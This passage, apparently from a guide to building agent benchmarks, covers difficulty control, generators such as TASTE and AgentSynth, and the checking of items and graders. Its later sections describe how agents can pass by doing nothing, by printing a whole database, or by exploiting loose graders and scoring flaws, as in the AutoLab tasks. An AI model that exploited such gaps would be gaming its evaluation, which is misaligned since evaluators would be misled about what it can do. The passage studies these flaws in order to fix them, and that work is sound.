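BeTaL uses only the gap, so it can reach its target through a setting unrelated to the intended ability. For example, in one arithmetic search the target was 25%, and o4-mini had solved every puzzle in the earlier rounds. Grok 4 then proposed eight squarings in a row, which turn 40 into a 411-digit number. The puzzle is supposed to test whether an agent can work out which operations lead from one number to another. Here every operation is a squaring, so there is hardly anything to work out, and an agent that fails probably fails because the numbers are too long to handle.

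The same thing could happen at the airline desk. Suppose the designer model tries two ways of making the complex items harder, again with invented numbers:

| Change to the settings | Items passed | Gap | Failures that involve a decoy booking or forbidden flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decoy bookings and two forbidden flights | 16 of 30 | 0.03 | 12 of 14 |
| 60 flights per search instead of 6 | 15 of 30 | 0 | 4 of 15 |

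BeTaL would choose the longer list of flights because its gap is smaller. Most failures would then come from the agent losing track of a long list, not from the decoys or the rule.

Unreliable tools would have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues made 10% or 30% of tool calls fail at random, one Qwen3.5 model scored lower across the different numbers of hidden slots and decoys. A search that could adjust the failure rate could lower an agent's score without making the planning harder.

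Even a setting that sounds relevant to difficulty may change other properties of the task. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, built a generator whose tasks always have eight operations, and varied the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. Lengthening the chain from one to eight leaves the amount of work the same but cuts the number of permitted orders from 40,320 to 1. The number of permitted orders also depends on how the dependencies are arranged. When the longest chain is two, a program that picks its order at random succeeds once in 16 attempts if the operations form four separate pairs, but once in 70 if four operations must all come before the other four.

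Anand and colleagues mostly tested simple programs with known limits, so the reason for each failure is clear, but the tests don't show how strongly the same settings affect language models. Their results show that difficulty can depend on the method an agent uses. When the number of options per operation rose from two to eight, a program that checks one option and then guesses went from passing every task to failing almost all of them. A program that first built an index of the options passed every task in a follow-up test with up to eight options. Similarly, an agent that reads through a list of 60 flights might fail, while one that can sort the list with a short script might not.

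Allowing retries can remove the difficulty. With 56 wrong attempts allowed, a program that guessed and ruled out each failed guess solved every task without keeping track of the information it was supposed to need. If the airline's booking tool rejected forbidden flights, an agent could find the permitted one by trial and error, without reading the policy. The tool should therefore accept the partner flight, and the grader should then mark the item as failed.

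AgentCE-Bench may also have a shortcut. Its program first looks for decoys that push a total over a cap, so a decoy will often have a higher price than the correct item, or more of some other capped quantity. An agent that always picked the cheapest candidate might avoid many decoys without considering the rest of the grid. Makers can test for this by running a simple program that only follows the shortcut. If that program passes more than a few items, the template needs different decoys.

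Test designers should also measure the intended feature in the finished items, because a setting doesn't guarantee that the items have it. In one of Anand and colleagues' checks, the program was set to generate tasks with four or eight changing values to track, but every operation queried the same value. A program that could remember only two values passed every task.

For the airline desk, the search should change only the number of decoy bookings and the number of forbidden flights. The length of the flight list, the reliability of the tools and the customer's behaviour should stay the same in every round. If the agent still passes 60% of the complex items when the target is 50%, accepting the 10-point gap is better than lengthening the flight list to close it.

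## Generating items with a language model

A language model can invent customers, requests and databases that no template writer thought of, but then no code computes the correct answers. If the model has to solve its own items to get the reference solutions, those solutions will be least reliable on the hardest items.

Discarding problems the model can't solve can also make a test set less original. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite short Python problems (not agent tasks) into easier, equally hard and harder ones. They kept a problem only if GPT-4o's solution passed GPT-4o's tests. People checked 100 problems from each of six sets and found 96% to 98% fully correct. But the filtered sets were less original than the unfiltered ones, which Garg and colleagues attributed to the model's trouble with unfamiliar problems.

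Most generators of agent items avoid this trade-off because the model never has to solve the finished item in one go.

### Building a long task from easy steps

AgentSynth, from Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, generates tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. Six language-model agents share the work:

1. A proposer reads a description of an invented user, looks at the screen and suggests a simple task.
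2. An executor attempts the task in at most ten steps.
3. A verifier judges from screenshots whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If the executor finished only part of the task, a reviser rewrites the description to match what it did.
5. A follow-up proposer looks at the new state of the screen and suggests the next small task, which goes back to the executor.
6. A summarizer turns the finished chain into one request that gives the overall goal but leaves out the steps.

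The level is the number of subtasks in the summary, from one to six, so a single chain yields an item at every level. The executor did one small task at a time, while the agent under test must plan the whole sequence. Xie and colleagues produced more than 6,000 tasks this way at about $0.60 per recorded run, and the success rate fell from 18% at level 1 to 4% at level 6.

The number of subtasks is easy to set, but changing it changes several other things at once. Between levels 1 and 6, the average number of steps rose from 5 to 45, the number of steps over which an agent had to remember something rose from 2 to 18, and the number of applications rose from 1.2 to 3.3. The subtasks also don't have to depend on one another. People rated 90% of a sample of 100 chains as coherent, but this only means that each subtask followed sensibly from the ones before. A chain in which an airline customer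 cancels one trip, adds a bag to another and then asks about a third would also be coherent, even though no subtask uses the result of an earlier one.

Errors early in a chain are serious because every higher level includes them. The verifier agreed with people on 88% of the sample. When Xie and colleagues slightly altered successful results, for example by saving a file under a slightly wrong name, the verifier still accepted 12% of them.

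*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends questions that one tool call can answer, such as who directed *Interstellar*. To deepen this question, a search agent finds a way to identify the film without its title, and a language model rewrites the question to hide the title: who directed the science fiction film released on 7 November 2014? The answer is still Christopher Nolan, but the agent being tested has to identify the film first. To widen a task, the model joins two questions, such as Apple's earnings per share and its price-earnings ratio for the same quarter, without making one step depend on another.

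TaskCraft keeps a simple question only if an agent with tools finds the answer within a few steps and a language model without tools doesn't. With improved prompts, 68.1% of candidate questions passed this test, and 51.2% of attempts to deepen a question succeeded. In a separate comparison, 18.5% of questions passed when GPT-4.1 wrote them freely, and 43.0% passed when it had to start from a document and a stated relation between the document and the answer.

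For longer tasks, TaskCraft has language models read the new wording and reject it if the description doesn't fit or the answer is easy to guess. No agent attempts the whole task, so TaskCraft can produce tasks that no current agent can do, but mistakes also get through. Human reviewers found that 83.3% of 60 simple questions had a single answer and that 82.3% of 48 deepened tasks were valid extensions. Even the *Interstellar* question is doubtful, since *Big Hero 6*, an animated film about a boy and a robot, opened in American cinemas on the same day. If 82.3% of extensions are valid and errors are independent, only about 56% of tasks extended three times would be sound.

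It's also unclear how much the number of extensions controls difficulty. When Shi and colleagues compared their tasks with GAIA's three levels, they grouped their own tasks by document type rather than by number of extensions. One agent passed 54.4% of the tasks about PDFs, 50.7% of those about web pages and 22.1% of those about images.

### Starting from the solution

TASTE, the method of Keren and colleagues, first chooses a sequence of tool names. A language model then writes a customer and a database for which those calls are the right solution. Authors normally work in the opposite order, writing the customer's story first and then deriving the tool calls from it.

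Most random sequences make no sense. For example, an agent can't change a reservation that it has just cancelled. TASTE therefore learns which calls can follow which. For every pair of calls, it counts how often each tool came next in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and separately in sequences that the model judged implausible. Each table of counts gives a score:

S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (Σ C⁺(c, t′) + N λ₀)

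Here t is the next tool, c the two calls before it, C⁺ the count from plausible sequences, and N the number of tools. The sum runs over all tools t′. The small number λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps a tool that has never come next from getting a score of zero. S⁻ is the same formula with the counts from implausible sequences. The chance of choosing t is then proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^γ

A tool is more likely to be chosen if it often came next in good sequences and rarely in bad ones. The weight λ, set to 1, determines how much the bad sequences matter. A higher exponent γ concentrates the choice on the best-scoring tools, and γ falls from 3 towards 1 during training.

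Suppose the airline desk has six tools, and the last two calls looked up a reservation and cancelled it. With invented counts, two possible next calls compare as follows:

| Next call | Plausible sequences | Implausible sequences | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺/S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| Change a reservation | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

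With γ = 1, the search is about 50 times as likely as the change, compared with 11 times without the bad examples.

The initial counts come from the reference solutions of existing items. The sampler then tries 3,000 times to produce a new sequence, and the judging model labels each new one. When the judging model rejects a sequence, it also marks the faulty calls, and only the runs of calls that end in a faulty call go into the table of bad examples.

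In the airline domain, 6.7% of tool sequences were plausible when the tools were chosen at random, 16.7% when the sampler used only the counts from existing items, and 86.7% after training. "Plausible" means only that a language model accepted the list of tool names. The sampler was trained on these judgments, so it may have learned the model's mistakes. All three percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests samples of 30. If so, the last figure is 26 of 30, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 95%.

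### From a sequence to a finished item

A benchmark made of the most likely sequences would be repetitive, so Keren and colleagues draw 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls and group them by similarity, into 50 groups for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the telephone company. The distance between two sequences is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights has a weight of 0.33, replacing it with an unrelated lookup has a weight of 0.66, and replacing it with a cancellation has a weight of 1. Adding or removing a call also has a weight of 1. From each group, TASTE takes the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others, or the next closest if the judging model rejects that one.

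A language model then writes a base item for each sequence, which is deliberately easy to understand. The model first writes the customer's story and the details of every call, then the database records that the calls need. Programs check that the records exist and that the reference calls run. A language model also compares the item with the policy, and an agent given scrambled, incomplete hints must solve it.

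TASTE hardens an item with three more requests to a language model. The model first plans a trap for each call that changes data, then adds decoys to the database, and finally rewrites the customer's instruction so that the customer is vague, misremembers facts or demands things the policy forbids. The reference solution stays the same. If the hardened item fails its checks, TASTE tries a milder version, and if that fails too, it keeps the base item. A finished set can therefore contain unhardened items, so makers who use TASTE for a top difficulty level need to record which version of each item they kept.

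The first two stages cost about $10 per domain and each item about $2.50, for a total of $725 for all 278 items. Keren and colleagues compared these items with the corrected τ²-bench items, using 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer. The success rates below are averages over those pairings.

| Domain | Success, existing items | Success, TASTE items | Calls per solution | Distinct runs of three calls |
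|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 59% | 36% | 2.8 → 11.4 | 24 → 333 |
| Shop | 69% | 48% | 4.8 → 10.7 | 92 → 418 |
| Telephone company (only calls that change data) | 60% | 47% | 4.5 → 6.5 | 86 → 365 |

The last column measures coverage, or how many different combinations of tools the items require. Part of the increase comes from longer solutions, since the airline solutions contain about six times as many runs of three calls as before. The share of those runs that are distinct also rose, from 32% to 71%. Asking a language model for sequences directly gives less variety. Out of 100 airline sequences, GPT-6 Luna wrote 56 different ones, compared with 68 from TASTE's sampler. GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly, but it kept combining them in the same ways.

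Wider coverage can make items less realistic, because real customers don't spread their requests evenly over all combinations. In one of the shop items, the sequence lists the product categories three times. To explain the third request, the writing model has the customer ask again, "claiming you accidentally closed the previous one."

The lower success rates are due partly to the traps and partly to the new items' longer solutions. The traps' effect depends a good deal on which model writes them. The drops of 36% to 55% mentioned earlier came from rewriting by Gemini 3 Pro. When GPT-5.2 did the rewriting, the same two agents' success rates fell by only 16% to 37%.

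The traps also work without a simulated customer. Keren and colleagues applied TASTE to AppWorld, in which agents write code that operates everyday apps. Four agents passed 84% to 86% of the base items and 50% to 60% of the hardened ones. But the harder items didn't separate the agents better. On a sample of AppWorld's original tasks, the best of the four agents scored 87.5% and the worst 41.7%. On the hardened items, the same two agents scored 56% and 54%. Each agent attempted each item only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these two agents shrank from 46 points to 2.

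### Taking Mara Lindt's request from basic to complex

In the basic airline item, the agent looks up Mara Lindt's account and her Chicago reservation, then cancels the trip. Hardening alone can't turn this into an intermediate item, because hardening doesn't add calls to the reference solution. For that, the makers need a longer sequence that begins with the same three calls.

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
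|---|---|---|
| Choose a longer sequence | Five more calls: look up the Boston reservation, search, change the outbound flight, search, change the return | The first three calls |
| Write the story and database | Mara Lindt also asks for two flight changes, at prices that make each one depend on the card's balance | The eight calls |
| Add decoys | Jonas Lindt's Chicago trip and the partner airline's return flight | The request and the reference solution |
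| Rewrite the request | She leaves out the passenger's name, says the card holds $250 and insists on the $90 flight | The reference solution |

The makers should stop after adding the decoys. The rewritten request would probably be even harder, but the specification requires the customer to be cooperative and her request to be the same at the intermediate and complex levels.

The second step also needs care, because a list of tool names doesn't show whether one call depends on another. The eight calls don't require the refund to pay for the outbound flight, so a language model might easily write a story in which Mara Lindt has plenty of money and the three changes are unrelated. The program from the previous section should therefore choose the prices, and the language model should write the story around them.

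TASTE's standard instructions would remove another part of the difficulty, because they require the customer to wait until the agent confirms one action before requesting the next. Mara Lindt would mention her return flight only after the outbound change, so no agent could make the changes in the wrong order. To keep this difficulty, she has to make all three requests in her first message.

Decoys can lose their effect in a similar way. In a hardened airline item from Keren and colleagues, the database has one booking to JFK airport and a decoy booking to Newark. If the agent tries to change the Newark booking, the customer has to stop it and point it to the right one, so an agent that picks the decoy but asks before acting can still pass. Mara Lindt's instructions should therefore contain no warning about Jonas Lindt's trip.

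### Revising items until an agent fails

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) revises items about scientific data using failed and successful attempts to answer them. It begins with a concept, which names a field, a kind of data and the analysis an agent should carry out. A recipe then specifies the question, the data files and a way to compute the answer, and an agent builds the item by running code. The same model attempts the item three times. A judge reads the attempts and decides whether the item has one checkable answer. If it does and all three attempts fail, the item counts as hard.

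If the item is too easy or unclear, an agent revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row it changes the concept, and it stops after ten rounds. In one case, the first version asked how many original molecules a sample contained, which could be answered by counting the distinct barcodes. The revision added reading errors like those sequencing machines make, so that one molecule could appear under several barcodes. In all three attempts at the revised item, the errors were counted as extra molecules. This is a good revision because the added difficulty is a problem that scientists have to handle in practice.

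Kim and colleagues generated 50 items per field with each of two models and ran ten agents on them. The table shows the agents' average accuracy in the two fields where the generated items could be compared with human-written ones.

| Field | Human-written | Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | Written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |

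Letting the generator read lessons from earlier revisions also helped it write harder items. In a materials science test, the solving model's success rate was 66.7% when the generator did not have these lessons and 35.0% when it did.

Three attempts are too few to establish that an item is hard. An agent that solves an item half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing it three times in a row. If ten rounds of revision left that success rate unchanged, there would still be a 74% chance that the agent would fail all three attempts in at least one round, and AutoSciBench would then stop revising and label the item hard.

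Selecting items that agents fail can also select for unclear items. Two language models judged how well each materials item could be checked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human-written items averaged 4.76, compared with 3.49 for items generated by Opus 4.8 and 3.93 for those generated by GPT-5.6 Sol. The generated items had a higher overall quality score only because the judges rated them more useful and better suited to agents.

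Still, most of the items seem solvable. Claude Opus 5, released after the generating models, passed 81.8% of the items Opus 4.8 generated, while Opus 4.8 itself passed 62.3%. AutoSciBench's items cost the most of those discussed here, at $22 to $58 each with Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Mining records of past work

Software projects keep public records of bugs, repairs and tests. Test makers can turn these into items like those in SWE-bench, using the developer's repair as the reference solution. The difficult part is getting an old version of the software to run. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, automate this step with a system called SetUpAgent.

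SetUpAgent uses a language model to read the project's documentation and propose commands to install and test it. It runs them in a clean environment, using only versions of other software that existed at the time of the bug report. If something fails, the model reads the error and corrects the commands, up to four times. SetUpAgent accepts the result if at least 95% of the tests pass. An item also needs at least one test that fails before the developer's repair and passes after it.

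Of 8,000 popular Python packages, 2,377 had a suitable licence and repair, and SetUpAgent could install 514 of those. The final set has 885 items from 366 projects, compared with 12 projects in SWE-bench. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures from a second set, built from applications, and most involved instructions spread over several web pages or a testing method that SetUpAgent didn't support. The final set therefore leaves out many projects that are hard to install, which may also be hard for agents to work on.

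Makers can't set the difficulty of a mined item, but they can sort items afterwards. The best predictor of difficulty was the number of lines in the developer's repair, while the length of the bug report didn't predict it at all. The rank correlation between repair length and one agent's success was −0.40 in the larger set and −0.28 in the other two, where −1 would mean that longer repairs always had lower success. These correlations are weak enough that levels sorted by repair length would overlap heavily.

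Mined items need longer repairs than SWE-bench items, but they aren't uniformly harder. Vergopoulos and colleagues report success rates up to 60% lower on mined items in the published version of their paper, and up to 40% lower in the preprint. But in the preprint, the strongest agent passed between 8% and 9% of the items in each of the three sets when it ran on GPT-4o mini.

The records can also have faults. *BenchMeUp* (2026), a paper on agents that build software benchmarks from a researcher's written specification, cites studies that found leaked solutions in SWE-bench as well as the weak tests mentioned earlier. An airline could mine old conversations in the same way and use the clerk's changes to the database as the reference solution. If the clerk gave an upset customer something the policy forbids, an agent that followed the policy would fail the item.

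### Choosing a design

| Design | Control over level | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSynth | Number of subtasks, which also changes memory and applications | Real software, invented goals; people found 91% of tasks feasible and realistic | Many applications and invented users | $0.60 per recorded run | Steps that don't depend on one another |
| TaskCraft | Number of extensions | Real documents, contrived questions | Web pages, PDFs and images | About 30 seconds per attempt | More than one correct answer |
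| TASTE | Length of the sequence, then traps | Plausible requests in odd combinations | Measured and deliberately spread | $2.50 per item | Calls without a natural reason, traps that the customer gives away |
| AutoSciBench | Revision until one agent fails | Real or simulated data, realistic analyses | Depends on the concepts | $22 to $114 per item | Unclear answers, chance failures |
| SetUpAgent | None, only sorting afterwards | Real work | Many projects, but only those that install | About 30 seconds per project attempted | Weak tests, vague bug reports |

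The 120 airline-desk items would cost about $310 with TASTE and $2,700 to $13,700 at AutoSciBench's prices. TASTE is also the better fit because the step from intermediate to complex requires adding decoys without changing the request or the reference solution, which TASTE can do. Its sequences can supply the variety that a single template lacks. For the upper levels, the makers might choose ten different sequences, have a program set the prices for each, and have the language model write four stories per sequence. This would give 40 intermediate items, and adding decoys to them would give the 40 complex items.

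## Checking that each item can be solved and is graded correctly

An item's instruction, database, reference solution and grader have to describe the same task. In the airline-desk set, a program supplies the prices and a language model writes the story around them, so the parts can easily conflict. If the story has Mara Lindt fly home on 18 June but the database lists return flights only for 19 June, every agent will fail. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) call such conflicts artifact drift.

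The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up from earlier audits and their own experience, covers task validity, outcome validity and how openly benchmark makers report known weaknesses. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the team assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

To check task validity, test makers confirm that the tools keep working, that the environment starts clean for every item and stays the same after release, that agents can't reach the answers, and that the reference solutions are correct. The requirements for outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. A grader that compares final states must accept every state that a successful agent could reach, and must also compare records that the agent shouldn't change. The target state must be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce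 it.

Flaws in items or graders can make scores too low or too high. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, website changes broke 13 of 46 browser items, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. The grader in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, relied on a log entry that could appear even when an attack had failed, and this raised scores by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues found a second flaw in CVE-Bench when agents consistently passed one kind of attack in trial runs.

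The checks below run from cheapest to most expensive, and an item goes on to the next one only if it passes.

| Check | Who or what does it | Typical fault it finds | Part of the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and references | Program | A record that doesn't exist | Task validity |
| Executing the reference solution | Program | A call that fails, or results that vary | Task validity |
| An agent that does nothing | Program | An item that needs no work | Both |
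| A solver | Program or language model | Missing information, no reachable solution | Task validity |
| Correct alternatives and near misses | Program, with a person judging surprises | A grader that is too strict or too loose | Outcome validity |
| Review of a sample | People | A misread rule, an ambiguous request | Both |

### From missing records to the do-nothing agent

TASTE, Keren and colleagues' generator, also runs its checks in this order. Its code looks up the records and runs the reference calls, and it also checks that every call has all its arguments and that the database has the right format. If any check fails, TASTE stops and passes the error to a language model, which tries to repair the item.

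For the airline desk, the code should also check that the finished item meets the template's price conditions, in case the language model changed a price when it wrote the database records. It can compare the names, dates and routes in her instruction with those records too.

The makers then run the reference solution in a fresh environment and grade the result, which should get full marks every time. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, the reference solution succeeded on all five repeats. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests biological image analysis, the benchmark's own correct answers score about 1.0 when run through the grader. One task has no answer file, so the makers couldn't test it this way.

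A reference solution can fail on replay because of the computer it runs on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) replayed the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench items. Of these, 22 failed, 10 gave no verdict and one had an environment that wouldn't build. They attributed these problems to their own setup and excluded the affected items. Makers who want others to run their test set should therefore replay its reference solutions on a second machine before release.

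A successful replay is weak evidence that the reference solution is right. The airline grader creates its target state by executing the reference calls, so replaying them will nearly always produce the same state. The faulty τ-bench item in which the reference solution sends a forbidden $150 certificate would pass this check.

Rana and Ivanov reduce drift by generating all four parts of an item from one specification. In their set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks, every reference solution received full marks, and an agent that did nothing received zero on every task. They acknowledge that a misunderstood business rule in the specification would still produce four parts that agree with one another but are all wrong.

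An agent that gives only empty responses costs almost nothing to run, and it passed 38% of τ-bench's airline items. In these items, the agent is supposed to refuse a forbidden request, which leaves the database unchanged, so doing nothing also passes. Only 6% of the shop items have this flaw. In some other items, the grader checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Together, the two flaws let agents that don't know the rules pass 40% of the airline items.

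An agent that never replies to the customer scores 38% on the 50 airline items, which makes real scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 14 evaluations on the same items, and at least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%, even though these agents tried to help the customer.

τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, still has this problem. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline items in it whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them, because the grader doesn't check for any information in the agent's messages either.

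Service desks do have to refuse requests, so it is better to add a task the agent must complete to these items than to delete them. In Mara Lindt's complex item, for example, the agent must not book the partner airline's flight but must book the $45 flight. If an item consists only of a refusal, the grader should at least check that the agent told the customer the reason for it.

When items have few possible answers, it is also useful to test an agent that acts at random. *CogArena* (2026), which presents a set of behavioural experiments for agents, ran such an agent ten times on each of ten tasks, and tightened, replaced or dropped four scoring criteria that random key presses had met too easily.

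### A verifier agent with partial hints

None of these checks shows that an agent could work out the solution from what the customer says. For this, Keren and colleagues use a verifier agent, a language model that attempts the item with incomplete hints. The hints are the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments masked. If a call has k arguments, TASTE masks 0.3 × k of them, rounded up, so a call with one to three arguments loses one and a call with four to six loses two. For Mara Lindt's intermediate item, three of the eight hints might look like this:

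| Reference call | Hint |
|---|---|
| Change flight (Boston outbound, the $380 departure, gift card) | Change flight (Boston outbound, ?, gift card) |
| Search flights (Boston, Denver, 19 June) | Search flights (Boston, ?, 19 June) |
| Cancel reservation (Chicago trip) | Cancel reservation (?) |

If the agent had the complete list of calls in the right order, it could copy them and pass without talking to the customer, even if the instruction lacked a necessary fact. Without hints, it might fail a valid item because the item is hard. Partial hints are a compromise in which the agent knows which tools it needs but still has to ask Mara Lindt what she wants and work out that the refund comes first. It gets two attempts, and an item passes if the final state is right.

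Keren and colleagues tested the verifier agent on existing τ²-bench items, using a corrected edition of the benchmark to label them. They called an item valid if the correctors had left it unchanged, and invalid if the correctors had changed an action or largely rewritten the instruction. They excluded items with trivial fixes. Precision is the share of accepted items that are valid, and recall is the share of valid items that the verifier accepts. The counts of accepted and rejected items below are calculated from the published percentages.

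| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 42 | 77 |
| Valid items rejected | About 10 | 13 |
| Invalid items | 8 | 9 |
| Invalid items accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the airline set, the verifier agent rejected all 8 invalid items, but also about 10 of the 42 valid ones. Because more than half of the roughly 18 rejected items were valid, a rejected item should be rechecked before it is deleted.

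The precision figures overstate how well the verifier screens out invalid items, because few of the tested items were invalid. Two of the nine invalid shop items passed, or 22%. If half of a new batch were invalid and the same pass rates held, precision would fall from 97% to about 79%. The verifier caught every invalid airline item, but there were only eight. A verifier that let through 20% of invalid items would still catch all eight about 17% of the time.

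The labels are also uncertain. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline items. Some of those changes may be minor, but a few of the 42 "valid" items were probably faulty. If so, some of the apparent false rejections were correct, and some of the acceptances were wrong.

The test used items written by people, but TASTE applies the verifier to items written by a language model. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the base items and verifies them. If it gets the refund rule wrong, it can write an item based on that error and then repeat the error when solving it. Keren and colleagues say the effect of using other models for these two jobs has not yet been established.

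They do have some direct evidence about the generated items. They examined by hand the 15 of the 278 items that none of the evaluated agents solved, and all 15 were valid. Unsolvable items would have been in this group, so there can't be many of them. This check would miss items with a wrong reference solution that some agent happened to match, and items whose grader is too lenient.

### How filtering removes hard items

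The verifier agent is most likely to fail on items that are hard for agents in general, so the valid items it rejects will tend to be the hardest. Keren and colleagues don't report how difficult their falsely rejected items were, but an example with invented numbers can show how this happens.

Suppose all 40 complex airline items are sound. On each attempt, the verifier agent has an 80% chance of solving each of the 20 easier items and a 30% chance of solving each of the 20 harder ones. The makers keep an item if the verifier solves it at least once. The agent being tested passes 60% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half, so its true success rate at this level is 40%. The last column assumes that a broken item has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt.

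| Attempts allowed | Easier items kept | Harder items kept | Tested agent's success rate on the items kept | Chance that a broken item passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 49% | 5% |
| 2 | 19 | 10 | 46% | 10% |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 43% | 19% |
| 8 | 20 | 19 | 41% | 34% |

With two attempts, half of the harder items disappear and the tested agent's score is 6 points too high. The loss can be hard to notice because TASTE falls back to milder versions, which keeps the set at its planned size.

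Running more attempts per item recovers most of the hard items. Gemini 3 Flash costs about $0.08 per run in the τ²-bench setup, so eight attempts on 40 items would cost about $25. But extra attempts also let more broken items through, especially ambiguous ones. If the customer says "the credit card" when two are on file, an agent that picks one at random has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. The makers should therefore also read the failed attempts on items that an agent eventually passes.

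The makers can also give stronger hints, by restoring the order of the calls or unmasking more arguments. This removes much of the intended difficulty, so an item that agents still fail is probably broken. But the hints come from the reference solution, so if that solution is wrong, they help an agent reach it anyway. For example, an agent given a hint to send a $150 certificate may well send it even if the policy forbids it. A pass with strong hints shows that the target state can be reached, but not that the instruction and the policy lead to it.

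A person should decide those cases. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with upset customers, had a person use the tools on selected items that every model had failed in all trials, and the person completed them. An appeal at the airline desk could work the same way. The reviewer gets the policy, the tools and the simulated customer, but not the reference solution. If the reviewer reaches the target state, the item goes back into the set at its original level.

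For items from a template, code can do part of the verifier's job without favouring items that language models find easy. In Mara Lindt's complex request, there are two Chicago trips to choose from, four return flights and six possible orders for the three changes, which gives 48 combinations. A program can try them all and confirm that only one final state satisfies both the request and the policy. It can't check whether her wording is clear, because it works from the prices and rules.

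Checking items with code can also remove hard ones when the problems are large. Rana and Ivanov's solver discarded 457 candidate tasks because it ran out of time, though some of them may have had solutions. Together, these tasks and the ones that quick rules had already ruled out were spread almost evenly over the easy, medium and hard levels.

### Testing the grader on correct alternatives and near misses

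So far, the grader has graded only the reference solution, an empty run and the verifier agent's output. Real agents will produce other correct results and many that are almost correct. Zhang and colleagues test graders on both kinds. They make near misses by leaving out one step of the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, and correct alternatives by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

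The grader accepted every correct alternative on 146 airline and banking items from τ²-bench. It made no mistakes on 89 items, but accepted at least one wrong but nearly correct result on 33 others, where it rejected only 53% of such results on average. The remaining 24 are the airline items whose reference solution changes nothing.

For Mara Lindt's complex item, a program could produce these variants:

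| Variant | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the grader gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra search before the first change | Pass | The grader compares the list of calls |
| Return flight changed before the outbound flight, but still to the $45 flight | Pass | The grader requires one order |
| Return flight left unchanged | Fail | The grader ignores the return flight |
| $30 return flight | Fail | The grader checks the date but not the flight |
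| Jonas Lindt's trip cancelled as well as hers | Fail | The grader checks only the records it expects to change |
| All changes made without asking her to confirm | Fail | The grader looks only at the database |

The last variant will pass because the final database is correct. To catch it, the makers need a second check on the messages. If they don't add one, they should state that the score doesn't cover this rule. The checklist's reporting part is meant for such disclosures.

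The variants need testing too. Zhang and colleagues delete one check from the grader and see whether any variant's verdict changes. If they delete the airline grader's comparison of Jonas Lindt's records and every verdict stays the same, no variant tests for unwanted changes to those records.

Programs can easily run all these checks, but a person has to judge the unexpected outcomes, because a damaged result isn't always wrong. On 33 Terminal-Bench items, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 shortened or altered results. Zhang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, often because the deleted line had no effect. Only the other 10 revealed faults in the tests.

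Some items need a language model as the grader, for example when the answer is a piece of writing. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, a model compares each answer with a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues gave this grader the same input twice for each of 500 tasks, and its verdict changed on 72 of them. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. Makers who use such a grader should run it several times and test it with answers just inside and just outside every limit.

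When a language model writes a grader as a program, the most common mistake is making it too strict. Graders written by Veritas, a system from Zhang and colleagues, rejected a do-nothing agent on 97% of the 33 Terminal-Bench items but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Veritas doesn't see the reference solution when it writes a grader, so test makers who have a reference solution can find most of these errors by running it and checking whether the grader accepts the result.

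When makers find a loose grader, one that accepts a wrong solution, they have to fix it without making it reject correct ones. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a new test counts as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong solution fails it. Even then, other gaps may remain. One software benchmark still had loose graders on 23 of 100 sampled tasks after 404 hours of repairs.

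### Earning points without the intended work

Variants of the reference solution can't reveal weaknesses that lie outside it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks in which agents improve programs or train models. They found that 24 had a flaw in the test procedure that could give an agent a score it hadn't earned by doing the intended work.

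| Kind of flaw | Tasks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring procedure can credit something other than the intended work | 11 | New secret inputs for each measured run, no stored results between runs, a check of the complete output |
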